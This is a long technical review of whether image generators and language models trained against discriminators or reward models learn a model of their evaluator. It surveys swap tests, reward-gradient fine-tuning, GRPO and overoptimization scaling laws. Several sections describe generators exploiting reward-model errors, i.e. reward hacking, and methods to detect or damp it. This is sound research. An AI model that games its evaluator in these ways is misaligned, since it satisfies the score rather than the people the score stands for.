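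In the penalized example, the slopes add up to 1, the generator's initial distance from the data. With a step size of 1, any run that starts at 1 and ends at 0 has the same total, whatever sequence of discriminators it went through. Once the generator has converged, θ therefore holds no information about any particular discriminator. A generator with millions of weights could hold such information, so this argument doesn't establish whether real GAN generators do.

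Guo, He and Morel (2026) derive a version of the running sum for full-size generators in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. The generator's expected output for a given noise input equals its output before training plus a weighted sum of corrections made throughout training, up to an error that shrinks with the learning rate. Each correction points toward images that are more common in the data and away from images the generator already makes too often. The weights depend on how similar the generator's gradients are for two noise inputs, so a correction to one image carries over to related ones. However, the formula assumes the discriminator is optimal at every step. Its corrections depend only on the data and the generator, so it omits the errors particular to each discriminator, which a swap test is meant to detect.

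### Exchanging discriminators between GANs

Researchers have scored generators with other GANs' discriminators since at least 2016, mostly to compare the GANs. In *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks*, Im, Jiang and colleagues (2016) trained two GANs separately and exchanged their discriminators. They divided the first discriminator's error rate on the second generator's images by the second discriminator's error rate on the first generator's images, so a ratio above 1 favors the second GAN. They also required the two discriminators to have similar error rates on unseen real images, much as the swap test requires equally accurate evaluators.

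Their GANs drew each picture in one, three or five steps. Each GAN's discriminator was tested on images from the other GANs. For GANs trained on photographs of churches, the one-step GAN's discriminator misjudged the three-step GAN's images 13.68 times as often as the three-step GAN's discriminator misjudged the one-step GAN's. The two discriminators had nearly equal error rates on unseen photographs. The three-step generator had evidently learned something that also worked on a discriminator it had never trained against. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the ratio for the same two designs was only 1.001, and the discriminators' error rates on real images differed more.

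The ratio can't show how much a generator has learned about its own discriminator. Suppose each generator fools its own discriminator 40% of the time and the other one 2% of the time. The ratio is 1, the same as if each generator fooled both discriminators 40% of the time. A generator may also fool a discriminator without having trained against one. Im and colleagues tested their discriminators on images of handwritten digits generated by DRAW, which trains without a discriminator. The one-step GAN's discriminator misclassified 34.7% of them, and the three-step GAN's misclassified 10.6%.

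In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) swapped generators and discriminators on a much larger scale. They saved 20 versions of the generator and discriminator from one training run on photographs of house numbers, then tested every generator against every discriminator. A generator's win rate was the share of images, real and generated, that the discriminator misclassified. The win rate averaged over all the discriminators tracked training progress about as well as a standard measure of image quality.

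The house-number generators kept improving against the whole collection of past and future discriminators, which would not happen if they had only followed their current discriminator. In the two-number GAN, for example, the six slopes in a cycle add up to zero, so every saved generator would get the same average score and a tournament would show no progress. Much of what the house-number generators learned must therefore have been useful against other discriminators too, and the simplest explanation is that they were learning about the data.

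A second tournament included models with different architectures and training objectives, one of which wasn't a GAN, and used discriminators from three of the GANs. Their rankings of unfamiliar generators broadly agreed with an established measure of image quality and, in the researchers' informal opinion, with human judgment. The discriminators had therefore learned much in common, and generators trained against them probably had too. But the ratings combine results from many discriminators, so they could easily hide any special advantage a generator had against its own discriminator.

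The direct counterpart of the experiment on digit classifiers would be to train two GANs that differ only in random seed, and compare each generator's success against its own discriminator with its success against the other. The result would be harder to interpret than it was for frozen classifiers, because a GAN's discriminator also adapts to its generator. A generator might do worse against its own discriminator, which has had thousands of updates to learn its particular flaws, than against one that has never seen them. This could cancel out any advantage the generator gained by adapting to its own discriminator, so a swap test could show no difference even if both had adapted.

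Olsson and colleagues found some signs of this adaptation when they distorted real photographs and scored the results. Even light random noise lowered the ratings severely, while blur had little effect. They suggest that the discriminators became sensitive to noise because generators often produce it early in training, and tolerant of blur because many of the real photographs are blurry. Covering most or all of an image with black rectangles lowered its rating surprisingly little. A discriminator learns to separate real images from the particular fakes it was trained on, and its training doesn't require it to reject anything else. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's reward for language models similarly depends on which student answers it was trained on. Its method keeps persistent comparisons in the discriminator's training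 to make the reward more stable.

The clearest case of a discriminator that stopped giving useful scores comes from a toy task in Olsson and colleagues' paper, where the data followed a bell-shaped distribution in several dimensions. The generator had learned this distribution by iteration 8,000, and discriminators saved from then on no longer gave useful scores, even to much earlier and worse generators. This agrees with the theory. Once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 wherever real or generated samples occur, and training no longer constrains its scores anywhere else. Discriminators trained against ten past generators as well as the current one could still score the early ones.

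For GANs, the recovery test would fail if used to reconstruct the final discriminator. The discriminator's scores outside the data are arbitrary, and training didn't require the generator to store them. A swap test would be equally uninformative, because results from a discriminator that can't recognize bad samples would mean little.

### Training a fresh discriminator

One can test a finished generator with a new classifier instead of a discriminator borrowed from another GAN. The classifier is trained to tell the generator's images from real ones, then tested on images it hasn't seen. If the generator matched the data, the classifier would be right about half the time. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) applied this test to GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms and faces. The GANs varied in size and had trained for 1 to 200 passes through the data.

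When the new classifiers worked directly on pixels, they separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every GAN, including those whose pictures looked good, because the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then replaced the pixels with features from a network already trained on ordinary photographs, which allowed the tests to distinguish better GANs from worse ones.

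The result is weaker evidence than it seems that the generators had learned to fool one discriminator and nothing else. Huang and colleagues list poorly designed layers for enlarging the generator's internal image as a known cause of checkerboards. A generator with such layers might leave the pattern in its images even if its discriminator penalized the pattern. The fresh classifier also isn't the neutral replacement that the swap test calls for, because it had the advantage of training on the finished generator's output, while the original discriminator trained against a generator that was still changing.

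The result does show that these generators were far from the ideal end point. By the formula for D*, an optimal discriminator would have given their images scores close to 0. Lopez-Paz and Oquab add that a GAN's own discriminator may have overfitted to artifacts of its generator, and so may do poorly as a general test of whether images are real. In that case the discriminator would hold detailed information about the generator, whether or not the generator held such information about the discriminator.

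In the recovery test, reconstructing the optimal discriminator D* doesn't show that a GAN generator's weights contain a model of its evaluator. D* depends only on the data and the generator's output, so anyone who has both can approximate it by training a fresh classifier. This works even for a generator that never trained against a discriminator, such as DRAW. The test could show that the weights contain such a model only if the reconstruction reproduced the actual discriminator's mistakes.

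### Anticipating the discriminator's response

An ordinary generator update treats the discriminator as fixed, even though the discriminator is about to respond. Metz and colleagues changed the update to take the response into account. Before each generator update, the training program makes a copy of the discriminator and puts the copy through K simulated updates against the current generator. The generator then trains on the updated copy's scores, and its gradient is calculated through the simulation as well:

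dV/dθ_G = ∂V/∂θ_G + (∂V/∂θ_K)(dθ_K/dθ_G)

θ_G stands for the generator's weights and θ_K for the copy's weights after K updates. The first term measures how V changes with the generator when the copy is held fixed. The second measures how a small change to the generator would change the copy, and how that would change V. Ordinary GAN training uses only the first term, even when the discriminator gets several real updates for each generator update. If the generator starts to collapse onto one image, the copy's updates lower that image's score, and the second term pushes against the collapse before the real discriminator has changed.

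The two-number GAN shows the effect. If the simulated discriminator takes a single step of size 1/2, its slope moves from ψ to ψ + θ/2. The generator then trains to lower θ(ψ + θ/2), whose derivative is ψ + θ. The first term contributes ψ + θ/2 and the second contributes the other θ/2. At the start, where θ = 1 and ψ = 0, an ordinary update leaves the generator where it is because the discriminator is flat. The new update moves the generator from 1 to 0, after which the discriminator doesn't change. Again, the pair reaches the solution in one update only because of the chosen values, and with smaller steps it would approach the solution gradually.

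The second term goes to zero as the number of simulated updates, K, becomes large. The copy approaches its best response to the generator, which leaves no further response to anticipate. At that best response, small changes to the copy's weights no longer affect V, so ∂V/∂θ_K is zero.

To measure mode collapse, Metz and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in each of the three color channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 images from each trained generator and used a digit classifier to count how many combinations appeared at least once. The table gives averages over several runs for discriminators a quarter and half the size of the generator.

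| Discriminator size | No simulated updates | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

With the smaller discriminator, ten simulated updates increased coverage more than tenfold. The runs varied a good deal, and the drop at one update for the larger discriminator is well within that variation. The method helped most when the discriminator was weak, and Metz and colleagues think it works partly by giving the discriminator more effective capacity. On the eight clusters, training the generator on the updated discriminator without the extra gradient worked less well than the full method, so the extra gradient itself seems to contribute.

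The gain in coverage may not be visible in individual images. On CIFAR-10, generators trained with and without simulated updates made images of similar visual quality. Metz and colleagues then searched for the noise input that brought each generator's output closest to a given training image. Of the four settings compared, ten simulated updates gave the closest match for 61.09% of the images, and no simulated updates gave it for 0.63%.

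Metz and colleagues write that the generator's actions "take into account how D will respond". This accurately describes training. The simulated discriminator even meets both conditions for an explicit model, since it represents the evaluator in detail and the training program can query it about any image. But it belongs to the training program, which makes a new copy for each generator update and doesn't use it after training ends. The finished generator has the same architecture as an ordinary one. Its only input is noise, which carries no information about the discriminator's current weights, so it has no basis for predicting the discriminator's next response.

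Some trace of the simulation could still remain in the generator's weights as an implicit model. Broad coverage is poor evidence of such a model, because generators also achieve it without training against a simulated discriminator. In Metz and colleagues' tests, reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 combinations with ordinary training. The R3GAN test on the same kind of data also reached all 1,000, using an objective that scores each generated image relative to a real one. With the same slope penalties, the classic objective covered 693. Huang and colleagues explain that the classic objective lets a generator succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, even if it leaves out much of the data. Comparing each fake with a real image keeps a boundary near every part of the data.

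## An image generator fine-tuned on a reward model's gradient

Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and need no discriminator. Developers often fine-tune them afterwards against a frozen reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The evaluator was also frozen for the networks that altered handwritten digits, but here the generator can already make good pictures before reward training starts. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which trains the generator on the reward model's input gradient.

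### Passing the gradient back through sampling

A diffusion model makes a picture from random noise by running one network many times. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program removes some of it. Clark and colleagues ran 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns a text prompt into an image. Their sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the finished image depends only on that noise, the prompt and the network's weights. Every step is differentiable, so the chain rule can carry the reward gradient from the finished image back through all of them.

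The gradient for an early step passes back through every later step, and each one multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives. If every step enlarged the gradient by 10%, fifty steps would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Clark and colleagues saw gradients explode, and got better results from a variant called DRaFT-K, which sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. They tested it with Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of images. The average score rose from 0.2695 before training to 0.3033 with the gradient passing through all 50 steps, to 0.3431 with the last ten, and to 0.3467 with only the last one. Another variant, DRaFT-LV, reached 0.3536. It adds fresh noise to the finished image and removes it in a single step, doing this twice to get a steadier gradient.

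Newer generators have the same problem, and are so large that storing every step's activations is infeasible. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates the image without tracking gradients and then recomputes a few chosen steps. The gradient passes through at most one of the matrices that cause it to explode.

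Training a model through the last step alone can change more than an image's final details. All 50 steps share the same weights, so a change learned at the last step affects the others too. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights only for the final part of sampling, the images changed substantially only if that part included at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

### What the added matrices hold

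Clark and colleagues froze the original weights and trained small additions to them, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where a layer of the original network computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes

W₀x + BAx

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries, while the thin matrices A and B, with an inner dimension of 8, have 16,000 in total. Everything the model learned from the reward is in these matrices, so deleting them restores the reference model exactly.

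Increasing a multiplier on BA from 0 to 1 changed the images smoothly from the original style to the tuned one. Adding together matrices trained on two reward models blended the two styles, with no further training.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why scaling works. Let θ₀ be the original weights and Δ the learned change, and suppose that the training loss near θ₀ + Δ is shaped like a bowl, (θ − θ₀ − Δ)ᵀH(θ − θ₀ − Δ), where H describes its curvature. Adding a penalty of λ(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀) for leaving the original weights moves the minimum to

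θ₀ + Δ/(1 + λ)

Clark and colleagues scaled the additions to 0.75 for one of their models, which is therefore like having trained it with a penalty of λ = 1/3. This holds only if training reached a minimum and the bowl shape extends most of the way back to θ₀.

All of this fits a shift toward images that the reward model scores highly, which doesn't require the network to contain a description of the reward model. The matrices alter the generator's activations, and training never requires them to output a score or to help rate an image that the generator didn't make. The tuned network might still compute something like a score along the way, but Clark and colleagues didn't probe for one.

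The shift depends on the reward model. Clark and colleagues trained separate generators on HPSv2, on PickScore (another model of human preferences) and on an aesthetic predictor that rates images from 1 to 10. Given the same prompts and starting noise, the three generators made quite different pictures. Training on HPSv2 generally led to more colorful, less photorealistic pictures. A generator trained on only 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal, also used its new style for other subjects. Another, trained on all three rewards, sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. This looks like a learned tendency applied where it doesn't fit, although the reward models might score detail highly even for those prompts.

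In another experiment, Clark and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier of photographs, as the evaluator. They trained the generator to make pictures from the prompt "mouse" that ResNet-50 would label "cat". The animals kept the shape of a mouse but took on the texture of a cat. Earlier work had found that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, so the generator had found a real weakness of its evaluator. Many classifiers probably share this weakness, however, and the paper reports neither a success rate nor results for a second classifier.

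In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) developed a method that could serve as a recovery test here. Given the same noisy picture, a reference model and a changed model predict slightly different directions for removing the noise. If both models are ideal, these differences are the gradient of a single function, unique up to a constant. The researchers train a separate network until its gradient matches the differences, and treat its output as a reward. They tried this on models that plan routes through mazes, where the changed model had learned from routes to one goal. The recovered reward peaked at the true goal 78% of the time.

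Nuti and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version that avoids harmful images, and the recovered function separated the two models' outputs with over 90% accuracy. But Safe Stable Diffusion has the same weights as the original and differs only in its sampling procedure, which steers away from undesirable prompts. The method can therefore recover a reward-like function where no reward model was involved. Success on a DRaFT model would be weak evidence of an implicit model of the evaluator unless the recovered function matched the real reward model's scores, including its mistakes. Nuti and colleagues did not test a generator trained on reward gradients.

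### Gradients against scores alone

The aesthetic predictor allows a direct comparison with score-only feedback. DDPO, which is essentially REINFORCE applied to the denoising steps, reached an average rating of 7.4 on the 45 animal prompts after 50,000 reward queries. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the same reward more than 200 times faster. (They obtained corrected DDPO results from its developers, because the published ones came from code with a bug.)

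This large difference in speed doesn't establish that the gradient-trained model ends up with more information about the evaluator, since both methods optimize the same score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis that gradient methods exploit a reward model's errors more readily because they have direct access to its gradient. The paper's own experiments show that score-only training exploits errors too. They trained a different image model, Janus-Pro, on several rewards in turn, and every version made pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head, while its reward rose. A fair test of the hypothesis, which neither paper ran, would train two copies of one generator to the same reward score, one with gradients and one without, and then compare them under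 a second reward model.

### Why the images become alike

DRaFT's images improved at first, but with more training on the aesthetic reward, the generator collapsed to very similar, high-scoring pictures. Clark and colleagues tried randomly disabling up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor during training, but the collapse still happened. Adding a reward for differences between images made the pictures more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores. They concluded that the collapse "points to deficiencies in existing rewards" and that efficient methods like theirs could help developers find and fix those deficiencies.

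Jena and colleagues reject this explanation. They prove that collapse maximizes expected reward, whatever the reward is. The reasoning is the same as for a GAN generator trained against a frozen discriminator. Suppose the two best images for a prompt score 0.90 and 0.89. A generator that makes them equally often averages 0.895, and one that always makes the first averages 0.90, so always making the top image is optimal however small its lead. The proof also explains why randomly disabling parts of the predictor didn't help. Averaging the predictor over the random choices gives another fixed reward with its own top image.

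The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution and is trained to completion, so it doesn't show how quickly a real one will collapse. It also doesn't show whether the winning image will be good. A perfect judge of single pictures would still drive the generator toward one picture per prompt, but people would like that picture. If the winner is garish or has extra limbs, the reward model is at fault. Clark and colleagues could also reply that people want variety, and that a reward which scores each picture separately is deficient because it can't express that preference. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the loss of diversity to the reward model's biases and tries to correct the reward signal. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) instead adds a diversity bonus designed to leave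 the optimal policy unchanged. If Jena and colleagues are right, that policy is itself collapsed, so the bonus can preserve variety only while training remains short of it.

A fully collapsed generator holds only the best-answer map, so it doesn't record whether the runner-up scored 0.89 or 0.50. A penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves variety, and the generator's probabilities then reflect the sizes of the differences in reward. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the ideal ratio of probabilities for two images that are equally likely under the reference model as exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the images' rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.01, an image scoring 0.90 should appear about 2.7 times as often as one scoring 0.89, and one scoring 0.50 should almost never appear.

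Jena and colleagues also found a way to restore variety after training. They use the reference model for the early sampling steps, which settle the overall composition, and gradually switch to the tuned model, which adds the details. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred these images to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality. The tuned model therefore seems to lose much of its variety in the early sampling steps, while much of the rewarded style can be added later.

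### Scoring the images with a second reward model

Clark and colleagues scored generators trained on PickScore with HPSv2, which makes a rough swap test.

| Generator | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-1 trained on PickScore | 0.2875 |
| DRaFT-LV trained on PickScore | 0.2870 |
| DRaFT-1 trained on HPSv2 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV trained on HPSv2 | 0.3536 |

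With DRaFT-1, training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score 23% as much as training on HPSv2 itself. The PickScore-trained model scored 0.2875 on HPSv2, higher than any untuned image model in the paper's comparison, the best of which scored 0.2786. DRaFT-LV, the stronger method, raised the HPSv2 score more than DRaFT-1 did when training on HPSv2, but no more than DRaFT-1 did when training on PickScore.

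Some of the 77% gap may reflect real differences in taste rather than exploitation of HPSv2's errors. The two reward models learned from different people's judgments of different images, whereas digit classifiers A and B differed only in their random starting weights. But both reward models started from the same pretrained network, OpenCLIP-H, and may have inherited some of the same errors, which would make the gap too small.

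Hong and colleagues found that shared errors are a serious problem for image reward models. They collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible structural faults and the other did not. HPSv2 scored the image without faults higher in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, where guessing would give 50%. ImageReward, a third preference model, reached 68% when ties counted as half. A generator could therefore produce many images with malformed hands and its score would drop little when one of these models replaced another.

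### Training on a flattened reward

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats this kind of exploitation as an adversarial attack by the generator on the reward model. It argues that a generator trained on reward gradients finds places where the reward is sharp, meaning a small change to the image causes a large change in score without making the picture any better.

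Their remedy is to replace the reward of an image x with the lowest reward among all images within a small distance ρ of it. Finding that minimum exactly would be expensive, so they take one step against the input gradient:

r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

Suppose the reward is −(y − 3)², except for a narrow spike at y = 10, where it jumps to 1. An ordinary search that found the spike would stay there. If ρ is 0.5, the flattened reward at 10 is −56.25, the value at the nearby point 10.5, while at 3 it is only −0.25, so training no longer favors the spike. Kim and Sim make the same kind of change to the generator's weights, shifting them slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before calculating each update. The method does not require retraining the reward model.

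To check the idea, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how sharp the reward was around the generated images during training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.802 with the images' PickScore and −0.669 with their ImageReward score. Many things changed together during training, so these correlations can't show that sharpness caused the lower scores.

The results of training on the flattened reward are better evidence. The table shows average scores on DrawBench, a standard set of prompts. AlignProp is a version of DRaFT-K that picks K at random for each update. ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there and trains on that image's reward.

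| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV, flattened | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
| ReFL, flattened | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

Flattening raised both scores that were not used in training. But it also raised the training reward, which is odd if it mainly stops the generator from exploiting that reward. Flattening may also improve training in general, especially for AlignProp, which often sends gradients back through many steps. The DRaFT-LV baseline also looks undertrained. It finished far behind ReFL, but it beat ReFL in Clark and colleagues' tests, which used a learning rate ten times higher for training on human preferences.

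Ordinary ReFL had a much higher training reward than ordinary DRaFT-LV and did better on both other measures. Up to that point, a higher HPSv2 score mostly came with improvements on other reward models. On a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL raised the training reward from 28.77 to 29.45 while PickScore fell from 22.45 to 22.38. With flattening, PickScore rose to 22.51 instead. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but acknowledge that this is too few for firm conclusions.

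### A swap test inside the training loop

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, trains using only the reward model's scores and uses other reward models to identify suspicious images. For each image, it calculates the share of the rest of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share that the image beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 25% on the others gets a suspicion score of 0.65. GARDO then penalizes moving away from the reference model only for the most suspicious images, about 10% of the total. It also updates the reference model periodically and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

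In one experiment, the reward was the accuracy of the text in the image, as judged by an automatic reader. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93, but the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 8.11. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.92 with an HPSv3 score of 9.75. A conventional penalty on every image gave an HPSv3 score of 9.89 but an accuracy of only 0.86. He and colleagues also report scores from ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but HPSv3 is a fairer check here because GARDO uses those other two models to pick out suspicious images.

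## A language model trained on a reward model's scores

Image generators can train on a reward model's gradient, but chatbots generally learn only from its scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot against a reward model, the chatbot samples each token from its own probabilities, and the chain rule can't be applied through that random step. The chatbot and the reward model may also divide text into different tokens.

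In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method today, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. If answer i scores r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − the group's average score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores)

The update makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 6 and 7. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the update favors every token of the last answer, including those that had no effect on the score. If the 7 came from a friendly closing sentence, this one update doesn't favor that sentence over the rest of the answer. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) explains why the policy can still learn to write such sentences. Over many fresh samples, the updates keep pushing features that go with a higher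 score in the same direction, while the pushes on irrelevant features cancel out.

Scores of 50, 60, 60 and 70 for the same answers would produce the same advantages, as would scores of 105, 106, 106 and 107. GRPO therefore discards the overall level and scale of each prompt's scores before updating the policy's weights.

### How much a score can convey

John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *LoRA Without Regret*, set an upper limit on what a policy can learn from one answer and its score. The update is G = S · A, where S is the direction that would make the answer more likely and A is the advantage. S depends only on the policy and the answer it happened to write, and would be the same under any reward model. The update can't reveal more about the reward model than A does:

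I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

The left side is the number of bits the update reveals about the reward function R, given everything earlier in training. H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, roughly the number of bits needed to record it. If the advantage can take only two values, the update reveals at most one bit about R, however many weights it changes.

In one of their experiments, the policy wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per answer, the run conveyed at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training on written examples conveys roughly one bit per token, so the same number of 1,000-token examples would have supplied 320 million bits. The smallest possible LoRA addition to their 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store 2 bits per parameter, which gives this addition room for 6 million bits. As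 the argument predicts, training only this addition worked as well as training all the weights.

By the same estimate, an 8-billion-parameter reward model could hold 16 billion bits, and 320,000 is 0.002% of that. A policy could still learn a lot about its reward model from scores, because most of what a reward model contains comes from the pretrained language model it was built on, and the policy often starts from the same one. The human comparisons add much less. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models on 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data. Each comparison records which of two answers a person preferred, so the choices contributed at most 42,537 bits. Someone who had the starting network, the training procedure and the texts of the answers would need only those bits to reconstruct the reward model, and 320,000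 scores could in principle supply them.

A real policy doesn't have those texts, and its scores give largely overlapping information. Suppose the reward model is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. Ten one-bit scores could identify it if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. But if the policy only wrote answers that all the candidates scored the same, its scores would never distinguish between them, however long it trained. The policy's narrow choice of answers is therefore probably a tighter restriction than the limit on bits, which alone doesn't rule out a detailed model of the evaluator.

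The one-bit figure also depends on the kind of feedback. Thinking Machines Lab rewarded correct answers, whereas a learned reward model gives graded scores. If training could distinguish 256 levels, each score would convey up to 8 bits. When every answer to a prompt gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from them. Thinking Machines Lab warn that their estimate may apply only to this family of algorithms. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) notes that rewards for individual tokens could convey more information as answers get longer.

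*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that scores can train a model effectively despite containing little information, because all of that information concerns the goal. Most of the information in written examples, by contrast, concerns incidental word choices. The essay assumes that the reward describes the goal perfectly. A learned reward model has errors, and its scores would direct the policy toward those errors just as precisely.

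### Training with thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues tested how small an update can be. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained only 13 new parameters, which occupy 26 bytes. Each sets how far to move the existing weights along a direction fixed before training. Training them with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training them on written solutions instead raised it to 83%.

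The gain may be smaller than it looks. In another of the paper's comparisons, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work, and the version with 13 trained parameters scored 91.8%. On harder problems, the average over six benchmarks still rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to match Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

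Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, produced small updates in a different way. They trained a model normally with reinforcement learning, trained a much smaller update to imitate it, and rounded that update's parameters. The resulting updates kept 84% to 97% of the original performance across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, this method earned about 10% more reward than training the small update directly. The size of a finished update can therefore understate what was needed to find it during training.

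Both papers rewarded correct answers, so they don't show how many parameters a policy needs to exploit a learned reward model. They do show that a small update is poor evidence that the policy has no model of its evaluator. A 26-byte update is too small to describe a reward model in any detail, but it can make the language model use something it already had. If pretraining has taught the model what graders tend to like, a tiny update might be enough to make its answers depend on that knowledge.

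### The value head

One widely used algorithm includes an explicit model of the evaluator by design. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call the industry standard for RLHF, a value function V trains alongside the policy. It takes the prompt and the answer so far, and predicts the score that the finished answer will get. Developers often build it as a value head, a small extra output layer on top of the policy's own network. In its simplest form, training reduces the squared error

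(V(prompt, answer so far) − final score)²

The prediction serves as a baseline, so if V predicts 6 for a prompt and the answer scores 7.5, the advantage is 1.5. If the prediction had already risen to 7 halfway through, the first half probably contributed more than the second. PPO can therefore assign credit within an answer, while basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

For an unfinished answer, the value head predicts the average score over all the ways the current policy might finish it. Its predictions depend on the policy as well as the reward model, so it is not a copy of the reward model and has to change when the policy does. It also learns only from answers the policy writes. If the training reward includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the value head learns to predict that too.

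The training program uses the value head, and the policy doesn't need it to choose the next token, so developers normally discard the head when training ends. But when the policy and value head share a network, training the head also changes the shared layers, which learn features that help predict the score. Those features can remain after the head is gone, whether or not the policy uses them. This complicates the probe test, because a probe could read the score from a PPO policy only because training the value head put that information there. It would be useful to run the same probe on two policies trained against the same reward model, one with a shared value head and one with GRPO.

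Some systems keep a value function for use after training. Pathmanathan and Huang describe earlier methods that use a value function to steer a language model's choice of words, because a reward model is designed to score only complete answers. The language model and value function together meet both conditions for an explicit model, because one part predicts the score and another acts on the prediction.

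GRPO has no value head. For each update, it uses the average score of a few answers as its baseline, then discards it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that value functions perform worse than GRPO-style methods on language models. If so, a language model doesn't need an explicit model of the evaluator to reach high scores. None of the 2026 experiments on exploiting reward models described below used one.

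### Past the peak

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and then trained policies on the proxies. They tracked the gold and proxy scores against the policy's distance from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of giving the answer to the reference model's.

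If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in their reinforcement learning runs follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 3 and β = 1, the gold score peaks at about 7.4 when d is also about 7.4, and is back to zero when d reaches 20. The proxy score can keep rising over this whole range.

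Gao and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones but peaked at a similar distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. At a given distance, a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect.

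*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. A rise and fall in quality is therefore not enough to show that a policy has learned the errors of a separate evaluator network.

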